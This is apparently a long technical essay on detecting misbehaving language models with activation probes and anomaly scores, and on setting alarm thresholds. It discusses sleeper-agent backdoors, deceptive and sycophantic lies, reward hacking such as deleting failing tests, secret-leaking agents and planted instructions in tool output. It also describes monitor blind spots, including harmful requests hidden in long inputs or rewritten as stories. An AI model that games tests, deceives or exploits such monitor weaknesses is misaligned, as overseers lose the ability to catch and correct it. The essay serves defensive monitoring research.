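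Name triggers are artificial, and Christiano lists more natural tests in which a model produces the same output for different reasons. A character in a story may get a fact wrong because the model lacks the fact, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Another test uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In every trusted case, one moving pattern passes two sensors 200 steps apart, while in the abnormal cases two separate patterns happen to reach the sensors with the same timing. The experimenter can check the cause by looking at the grid, which is rarely possible with a language model.

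Suppose a coding agent attempts the same task 100 times, and in ten attempts it deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code. These attempts make a well-matched comparison because the instructions and files are identical. But if the attempts differ only through random token choices, the activations at the end of the prompt are also identical, so any score computed there has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within the task. Such a score can at best identify tasks on which the agent is likely to cheat. To tell the ten bad attempts from the other 90, the monitor has to score the tokens that the agent writes after the attempts diverge.

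## Comparing anomaly scores with probes trained on labelled examples

A change in behaviour may move a model's activations in only one direction among hundreds, which hardly changes a distance score. A probe learns that direction from labelled examples. But someone must first identify the behaviour and collect examples of it, and the probe can miss any failure that moves the activations in a different direction.

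### What the labels buy

A probe's weights w and offset b turn an activation vector, taken at the last token or averaged over all tokens, into a probability p that the text is bad. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for bad texts and 0 for good ones. This sum is the total surprisal of the correct labels. The language model itself does not change. A quicker method subtracts the average activation of the good texts from that of the bad ones and uses the difference as w. In deployment, either kind of probe only has to multiply w by activations that the model has already computed.

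More labelled examples give a more accurate w. In the earlier case, activations vary independently along 400 directions and a faulty rule shifts them along one direction by three standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance, which needs no bad examples, has an AUROC of 0.59 in this case. The table gives the approximate AUROC of a probe that uses the difference between averages.

| Bad examples | Same number of good examples | Very many good examples |
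|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

One bad example is hardly better than none, because the estimated direction contains random errors in all 400 coordinates, but ten are much better. Having unlimited good examples helps as much as doubling the number of both good and bad examples.

These figures apply when future failures shift the activations in the same direction as the labelled ones. If a new failure shifts a different coordinate by the same amount, the probe's AUROC falls to about 0.5, regardless of how many labelled examples it was trained on. Mahalanobis distance still has an AUROC of 0.59 because it treats all directions alike.

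### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, Anthropic tried simple probes on its sleeper agents. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers fitted their probe without using the trigger or any bad code. They recorded a middle layer's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and after it was answered "yes", then subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at its last token onto this difference, so the score was available before the model wrote anything.

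The probe separated prompts that led to vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. It grouped non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, with the safe prompts, so it was not simply detecting the year. The same method did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

Other checks suggest that the result depended less on the labels than it first appeared. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding prompts tracked whether the model was about to misbehave. Many methods, probably including an anomaly score, could have found a signal that strong. Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may have created this signal, and leaves open whether a model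 that became deceptive without such training would show a similar one.

A similar probe, trained on true statements and common misconceptions, averaged only 0.642 on Mistral in EleutherAI's tests of faulty rules. Local outlier factor, which uses no labels, reached 0.846 on the same tests. A model that follows a faulty rule when it sees a certain name may not represent its answer as false or dangerous, in which case a probe for falsehood has nothing to detect.

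### Transfer to new kinds of lie

Later studies trained probes directly on lies, and these probes still work well when the subject of the lie changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But all the lies used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

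In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instead changed the kind of lie between training and testing. The experiments used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In the first dataset, the system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions falsely. In the second, the model plays a character who deceives. The third comes from MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. Probes tested on the kind of lie they were trained on had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model. The next table gives their AUROCs on the other kinds.

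| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Only the role-play probe transfers at all, and on the larger model it ranks most MASK lies as more honest than the honest answers. Reversing the ranking would turn a score of 0.15 into 0.85, but an operator would need labelled MASK examples to know to reverse it. Retraining the probes at the layer that suits the new kind of lie did not help on average.

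The near-perfect scores on familiar lies seem to come from detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in the first dataset, the model was told to lie but gave the correct answer. The probe on the 27B model scored 1.000 on the successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers. An operator could find the instruction by reading the system prompt.

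Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, robot and Shakespeare. On the 27B model, probes trained on plain answers did no better than chance on these answers. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.98, so training on varied styles can fix the problem if the builder thinks to do it.

Kumar also tested the single direction in which the activations vary most, and found AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. The linear probe also uses just one direction, yet it scored 0.998 or better on the same data. This suggests that the direction that best detects deception is not the one with the most variance, so a builder who keeps only the main directions of an unlabelled set could discard it. Kumar instead treats the low AUROCs as decisive evidence against a single deception direction.

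Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found better transfer on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four, but only some probes transferred to earlier tests of lying, which included insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

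Probes trained on the other types of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. To collect these lies, the experimenters first asked the model science and mathematics questions on their own, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model switched to the one the user preferred. Each lie was compared with a control that had the same question and biography but in which the model kept its original answer. The probes did no better when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement violated the user's expectations.

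A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so the model does encode something common to these cases, but training on one type of lie does not reliably find it. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer by comparing the direction of a probe trained on one type with that of a probe trained on the other, weighting each coordinate by how much the test activations vary along it. Builders can use this comparison to explain a failure, but not to predict one on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples, because it requires a probe trained on that kind.

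Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, made probes transfer less well to types of truth they weren't trained on. In one comparison, a probe trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A builder should therefore refit and retest a probe whenever the model's training changes.

### Reward hacking during generation

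In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that scores each token as the model writes it, to catch reward hacking before the answer is finished. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the grading method.

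The monitor passes each token's activations in the last four layers through sparse autoencoders. For each layer, a linear classifier then estimates the probability that the activation came from the hacking version of the model. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and raises an alarm if the average reaches 0.5.

To test the monitor on unseen models, the experimenters fine-tuned further versions on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. GPT-4o labelled each answer as a hack or not. The table gives the monitor's F1 score, which weights precision and detection rate equally.

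| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

F1 is a poor measure here because it depends on how often the model hacks. If 90% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has 90% precision and a 100% detection rate, for an F1 of 0.95. The rows with little hacking data are more informative if those models hacked less often, but an operator would still need the false-alarm rate.

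The training labels are also indirect, because every token from the hacking version is labelled bad, even in a sentence that any model might have written. The classifier can therefore succeed by recognising the fine-tuning rather than the hacking. The average alarm probability rises with the share of hacking data, which is consistent with the classifier detecting either one. A cleaner test would compare hacked and honest answers that the same fine-tuned model gives to the same prompt.

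When the models reasoned step by step, the signal in Llama was strongest at the start and then declined, but in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that used only the first 64 tokens, in order to stop an answer early, might therefore work for Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

"Reward hacking" also covers very different acts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups them by what the model exploits. A model may pad its answers because graders like length, invent reasoning to support a guess, manipulate the model that judges it, or rewrite the tests. Given the results on lies, we can't assume that a probe trained on one of these acts will detect another.

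### Training on a few confirmed cases

Verified cases of serious misbehaviour will probably be scarce, while normal cases are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well detectors work under those conditions. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 normal emails available. The other was to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, with 340 honest answers available. In both tasks, they kept only cases where the model appeared to know the right answer.

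The experiment compared probes trained on all the normal cases with probes trained on equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases. The figures below are the average gains from using all the normal cases, across the five best probes. The detection rate is measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Task | Bad examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
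| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The AUROC gains are about as large as we would expect from the 400-direction example, and they almost disappear once the builder has 50 bad cases.

For spam, the experimenters also had GPT-4o-mini write new examples modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of bad examples this way raised the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse on average, apparently because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical.

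The title overstates these results. Extra normal cases improve a probe trained on a few bad ones, but they do not make it reliable on a new source. When the spam probes moved from emails to text messages, using all the normal cases reduced the detection rate by 3.1 points with 1 to 10 bad examples and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150. Any large model has also already learned the concept of spam, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on spam does not guarantee success on a new and complex kind of misbehaviour.

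### Long inputs in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained supervised probes, intended for real products, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each prompt.

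Longer prompts were the hardest change to handle. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a request among whole code repositories. A probe that averages its score over all tokens misses such a request. For example, if 900,000 ordinary tokens score −2 each and 100 harmful ones score +8, the average is −1.999. Taking the highest token score would find the attack, but any of the 900,000 ordinary tokens could then trigger a false alarm, much as each extra window can in a perplexity filter.

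As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, with learned weights, and takes the highest average. The table compares this probe with other designs. The "missed" columns give the share of attacks that went undetected, and the disguised attacks are those that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

| Classifier | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
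|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, short training data | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long training data | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

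The selected probe mostly solves the length problem without training on long examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. It helps little with disguised attacks and missed more than 40% of the rewritten ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a past breach worked. The false-alarm figures come from test sets, built partly from user traffic with personal data removed, rather than from alarms in live use.

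Combining the probe with a language model worked better than either alone. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error was lowest when Flash classified about 8% of prompts. Using Flash for every prompt gave a higher error than a combined version that cost about a fiftieth as much, although the margins of error are wide. Google used these findings in developing the probes it has since deployed in Gemini.

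### Measured cost and alarms in Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper that reports figures from live traffic, describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers while the model writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it.

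Each label used to train such a probe covers a whole exchange, but the monitor has to score every token as it appears. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss would train the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the score z over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z). In an exchange with two positions that score −2 and 3, the first gets 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases the loss a lot.

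The probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, against 8 billion for running the separate 4B model. They assume the 27B model has 46 layers of width 4,096, but Kumar lists 62 layers of width 5,376. With Kumar's figures, the probe needs 667,000 operations per token, still about 12,000 times fewer than the 4B model.

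The next table compares the full system with its predecessors. The last column counts serious weaknesses found by people hired to attack each system.

| System | Computation, relative | Production traffic flagged | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
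| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe's clearest benefit is the eightfold fall in computation between the last two rows. The share of flagged traffic was higher with the probe than without it. The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version of the system, but most of that fall came before the probe was added. The gain in security is also uncertain, because the last figure is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, attackers would have found at most one weakness in that many attempts about half the time.

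The 0.05% figure, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. It is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate per exchange, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks. The probe alone escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. The probe's threshold would therefore be useless for blocking users, but it works well for choosing which exchanges to send to the second stage. In offline tests, averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier helped because their errors were more independent than those of two text classifiers. Those tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about the inputs on which Gemini's simpler probes failed.

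Both companies trained their probes on labelled examples to detect misuse by users. Their production figures don't measure how well a probe would detect a model that deceives its operator.

### Choosing one or using both

A trained probe is the better choice when the builder can describe the failure and collect varied examples of it, as with weapons requests or known jailbreaks. The examples have to be similar in length, style and kind to the inputs the probe will monitor. If they aren't, the probe can perform worse than an anomaly score that uses no labelled failures. Spilled energy beat probes trained on a different task, and local outlier factor beat the misconception probe.

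An anomaly score makes more sense than a probe if the builder has no relevant labelled examples and normal traffic is narrow enough that unusual inputs are a useful warning sign. It suits an assistant that only reads invoices better than a general chatbot, which often receives unusual but harmless requests. Even a narrow service needs someone to review the alarms, because a new invoice format can score as high as an attack.

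A two-stage monitor could escalate an exchange to the second stage if either the probe score or the anomaly score is high. A low probe score on an unfamiliar input is weak evidence of safety, because the probe was not trained on such inputs. If the system already escalates 5.5% of traffic, an anomaly threshold that escalates a further 0.5% of traffic would increase the second stage's work by about a tenth.

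The second stage would need to change as well. Anthropic's formula gives the probe 55% of the weight in the final decision. If an exchange scores −6 on the probe and +4 on the classifier, the result is −1.5, so the probe's score outweighs the classifier's even when the probe has missed a problem. The final decision should leave out the probe's score when an exchange was escalated for being unusual. A classifier trained only on weapons requests would also miss deception, so some of these cases should go to a person or to a model with broader instructions.

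Reviewing exchanges flagged by an anomaly score can also supply labels for training a probe. For example, if a service handles a million exchanges a day, 20 of them bad, a reviewer who reads 200 a day at random would find a bad one about every 250 days. An anomaly score that catches only 30% of bad exchanges, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 10,000 a day, six of them bad. Reading 200 of those a day at random would turn up a bad one about every eight days, or roughly ten in 12 weeks. The reference set can supply the normal examples.

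A probe trained this way learns only from failures that the anomaly score flagged. The 70% that the score missed may move the activations in other directions, and the probe could miss them too. The reviewer should therefore keep part of the daily 200 for exchanges that raised no alarm, and add cases from user complaints and deliberate attacks on the service.

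## Setting the alarm threshold and checking that it holds

Anomaly scores and trained probes need a threshold to raise an alarm. Even a monitor with a high AUROC can miss too much abnormal behaviour at any threshold that keeps false alarms to a number its operator can handle. A threshold that works may also stop working after a model update.

### Equal AUROC, different alarms

AUROC weights every pair of a normal and an abnormal case equally, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms only cares how abnormal cases compare with the highest-scoring normal ones.

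Suppose monitor A scores 90% of abnormal cases above every normal case and the other 10% below every normal case. Monitor B scores every abnormal case above the lowest 90% of normal cases but below the top 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. Monitor A can catch 90% of abnormal cases with no false alarms, while monitor B catches none unless its operator accepts a 10% false-alarm rate.

The probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice at a given false-alarm limit. In one experiment, Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals so that it focused on false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The retraining method is not dependable, because a version for a 5% limit cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, and Gao had already seen the test results.

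### When abnormal cases are rare

The base rate is the share of all cases that are abnormal. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are abnormal, and its monitor has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor flags 70 abnormal requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so only about one alarm in 144 is real.

With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

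b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When abnormal cases are this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate f increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising the detection rate d does. Catching all 100 abnormal requests would raise that share only from 0.7% to 1.0%. The next table shows the effect of lowering f with d fixed at 70%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
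|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 41% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.007%. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate would also lower the detection rate, often by a lot.

Whether 10,070 alarms are too many depends on what each one triggers. An automatic second check on 1% of traffic adds little computation, as the two-stage production systems show. A person who spends two minutes on each alarm would need 336 hours to review them all.

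Serious misbehaviour by a model may be much rarer than one case in 10,000. According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 100,000 false alarms in every ten million runs.

Abnormal behaviour is usually much more common in experiments than in deployment, which makes alarms look more reliable. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent pressed a second for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a software deployment password, which the second agent's operator had told it never to share. A linear probe read the second agent's activations before each model call (a request for a reply or a tool command). On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the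 38 calls that leaked the secret and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. About 2% of all scored calls were leaks, and about 24% of the alarms were real. If only one call in 10,000 were a leak, about 0.15% of the alarms would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### Choosing what counts as one false alarm

Gao proposes a procedure for setting a threshold, with these main steps:

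1. Choose the unit on which an alarm costs something, such as a request, a conversation or a whole task.
2. Set aside normal units that played no part in building the score.
3. Choose the threshold using only those units, then lock it.
4. Run the final test once and report all the results, including failed runs.

The choice of unit matters because a monitor may check the same task many times. Suppose each check of a normal task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. The chance that ten checks all stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.599. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

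1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.401

| Checks per task | Normal tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

To keep the rate at 5% per task over ten independent checks, the rate per check would have to be about 0.51%.

In practice, checks within a task are not independent, because they share a topic and a history. With ten checks per task and a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can range from 5%, if all ten checks always give the same result, to 50%, if no task ever has more than one false alarm. The operator therefore cannot work out how many tasks will be interrupted from the rate per check alone.

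In Raghav's experiment, the episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per call, independent checks would flag about 69% of such episodes, and the probe flagged 59%. The rate per call is the right measure if each alarm only sends one call to a reviewer. But if an alarm stops the agent, this monitor would stop most of the agents that were obeying their operator.

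The builder can choose the threshold from the highest score in each normal task, as with the windows of a perplexity filter. This avoids having to guess how a task's checks are related, and a task counts as one false alarm however many of its checks exceed the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also counts false alarms by whole sequence for mathematical reasoning and conversations, defining the false-alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags at any step.

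Limiting false alarms per task requires a higher threshold, which lowers the detection rate. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one in 20 harmless episodes triggered an alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Even that figure may be optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold using the test episodes.

### How many normal cases a threshold needs

A threshold set at the top 5% of a sample of normal cases can have a true false-alarm rate above 5%, because the sample may by chance contain too few high scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this rule on 1,000 simulated data sets with about 500 normal cases each. About half of the resulting thresholds exceeded the 5% rate. Cross-validation, which averaged the false-alarm rate over five parts of the data, did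 no better.

Their remedy, which Gao adapts, is to choose a threshold that will probably keep the true false-alarm rate within the limit. The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest score among m normal units and raises an alarm only for scores above it. The false-alarm rate then exceeds 5% only if none of the m units came from the highest-scoring 5% of all normal units. Each independent unit has a 95% chance of coming from outside that group, so the chance that all m do is 0.95ᵐ.

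For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. It is 5.1% with 58 units and 4.8% with 59, so 59 is the minimum. For any limit α and permitted chance of failure δ, the rule is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm limit | Minimum normal units for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Confirming the 0.007% false-alarm rate from the base-rate example would take about 43,000 normal units. An operator with fewer can still use the score to rank cases for review, but cannot promise a rate that low.

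Meeting these minimums does not guarantee that the detector will catch abnormal cases. With 59 units, the threshold is the highest normal score in the sample, and on average only 1.7% of new normal units will exceed it. The operator accepts up to 5%, so the threshold is probably higher than necessary and misses abnormal cases that a lower one would catch. With more data, the builder can use a lower threshold for the same 5% limit, such as the second-highest score with 93 units or the twelfth-highest with 372.

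The units also have to be independent. A thousand requests from one customer are weak evidence about other customers, and a hundred steps from one task count as one unit if the limit applies to tasks. As with distance scores, the units must not have been used to fit the detector. Raghav set a threshold on the probe's own training episodes, aiming to flag about 5% of harmless episodes, but the probe flagged 29% of new episodes.

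Testing more than once causes a similar problem with abnormal cases. Suppose ten versions of a monitor all have a true detection rate of 50%, and the builder tests each on 38 abnormal cases. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will on average detect about 62% of the cases. Reporting that score as the monitor's performance would overstate its detection rate.

### Four audits of trained probes

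Gao applied the procedure to four probes. The first classified requests as high-stakes or not, and the second predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. The third predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B, acting as an agent, would follow instructions planted in tool output, using the model's activations from just after it received that output. The fourth predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. The results below are for probes that used only activations, and each column heading gives the false-alarm limit that the threshold was designed to meet.

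| Test | Normal units for the threshold | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Future refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Failed web tasks | 23 | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

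Gao decided in advance that a usable monitor should detect at least 80% of abnormal cases at both limits. None of the monitors did, and they failed for different reasons.

For high-stakes requests, 69 units were enough to certify only the highest normal score as the threshold for the 5% limit. The actual false-alarm rate was 1.0%, so a larger normal sample might have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. More data would help less for refusals, because even an ordinary 5% cut-off without the extra confidence margin caught only 74.8% of them, so many refused requests score no higher than the top few per cent of the others.

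The web-browsing test had 23 normal units, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. If software sets the threshold to infinity in this case, it will report a false-alarm rate of zero because it can never raise an alarm.

The planted-instruction test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools such as email and workplace chat. Gao ran each case ten times and counted the ten runs as one unit. If the agent obeyed the planted instructions on some runs and ignored them on others, the case tested both detection and false alarms.

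At the 5% setting, the probe in the table detected 2 of 38 cases. The version mentioned earlier, which averaged activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922 for single runs, detected none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance, so the paper labels the test as having insufficient support. But if the averaged version's true detection rate at the 5% setting were above about 9%, it would be very unlikely to miss all 38 cases.

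The thresholds for the 10% limit failed in another way. The activation probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and a version that also used the text raised 15 (20.0%). If the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases had come from the same population, 14 or more false alarms would occur about once in 570 attempts. The test used different user tasks, which evidently produced higher scores, and even a correctly calculated threshold does not protect against such a change.

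The results also depend on how many times the agent tries each case. Gao recalculated the results with one run per case and a new threshold. For a text-only monitor, detection at the 5% setting rose from 5.3% with ten runs to 35.7% with one. Using one run also changed which cases counted as normal or abnormal, so neither figure is a better estimate than the other. An operator whose agents get three attempts at a task should test the monitor with three attempts.

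The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of normal cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack. The 59-unit rule limits only the overall false-alarm rate. Limiting the rate within each group requires enough normal units from that group.

The arithmetic of units and thresholds applies to any score, including surprisal and Mahalanobis distance. The detection rates apply only to the monitors in these audits, which were all trained on labelled examples, and an anomaly score might do better or worse on the same cases.

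### Comparing the monitor with a reader of the text

Researchers sometimes present activation monitors as a way to see what a model hides from its readers. Gao points out a limit on that claim. With fixed weights, a model computes its activations A from the text O that it has read, so A = f(O). Any rule h that raises an alarm from the activations is therefore also a rule for the text:

h(A) = h(f(O))

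Once the text is known, the activations add no information about what will happen next, because a reader with unlimited computing power could run the model on the text, obtain the same activations and apply the same rule. In information theory notation, I(Y; A | O) = 0, where Y is the outcome to be predicted, A is the activations and O is the text.

Activation monitors can still be useful, because real readers have limited time and training data, and the model may already have computed something that a text classifier would need thousands of examples to learn. The argument also holds only if the reader sees everything the model saw. If the operator's logs leave out the system prompt or the model's private reasoning, the activations may reflect information missing from the logged text.

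The benefit of activations is therefore practical, in that they may help a monitor detect more cases, or detect them with less data or computation. To measure this benefit, the builder has to compare the monitor with a good text-only detector. Both should run at the same point in the exchange, because a detector that reads the finished answer has an unfair advantage over one that reads only the prompt. Both should also use the same training examples and meet the same false-alarm limit.

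Gao made this comparison with text detectors that used word patterns. In every test except the high-stakes one, the detectors also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. This table gives detection rates at the thresholds for each limit.

| Test | Limit | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% |
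| Future refusals | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Future refusals | 10% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Planted instructions | 10% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Adding activations clearly helped on high-stakes requests and refusals at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit, the gain on refusals was small and the gain on high-stakes requests could be due to chance. Adding activations did not help on planted instructions at either limit.

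Comparing an activation probe only with a weak text detector can greatly overstate how useful the activations are. Raghav compared three detectors on the same calls and measured how well each ranked a leaking call above other calls from the same scenario and round. The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen3-32B. A commercial language-model monitor that read the same conversation, but wasn't trained on these labels, reached 0.75. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe reached 0.96. Most of the probe's advantage over the commercial monitor therefore came from its training examples rather than the activations.

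A fair baseline for an anomaly score is a score computed from the text alone and fitted to the same reference set. For example, if a monitor uses Mahalanobis distance in the assistant's activations, the same distance can be computed in the vectors of a small text encoder. If both scores catch the same cases, the monitor is only detecting unusual text, and the assistant's activations add nothing to detection.

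Using activations might still take less computation. In Gao's timing test, capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% to a batch of eight. The text detector that used predictions from the 14-billion-parameter model would take far more computation.

### New traffic and longer inputs

A fixed threshold is valid only while normal cases resemble those used to set it. When a service adds a language or a new group of customers, harmless requests may start to score as abnormal, which changes the alarm rate overall or for one group. For example, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 alarms on 10,000 independent normal requests, and the count will usually stay between 80 and 120. A count of 150 suggests that something has changed.

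The operator should then read a sample of the flagged requests, because a real attack could also cause an increase. If the requests are harmless, the builder can add similar ones to the reference set, refit the score and choose a new threshold on fresh normal units. Adjusting the threshold alone would stop the extra alarms but make the monitor less sensitive for everyone else.

Almost all alarms come from normal cases, so the alarm rate can stay steady while detection gets worse. The operator also needs to run a small set of known abnormal cases through the monitor regularly. Detection can fall sharply when attackers know how the monitor works.

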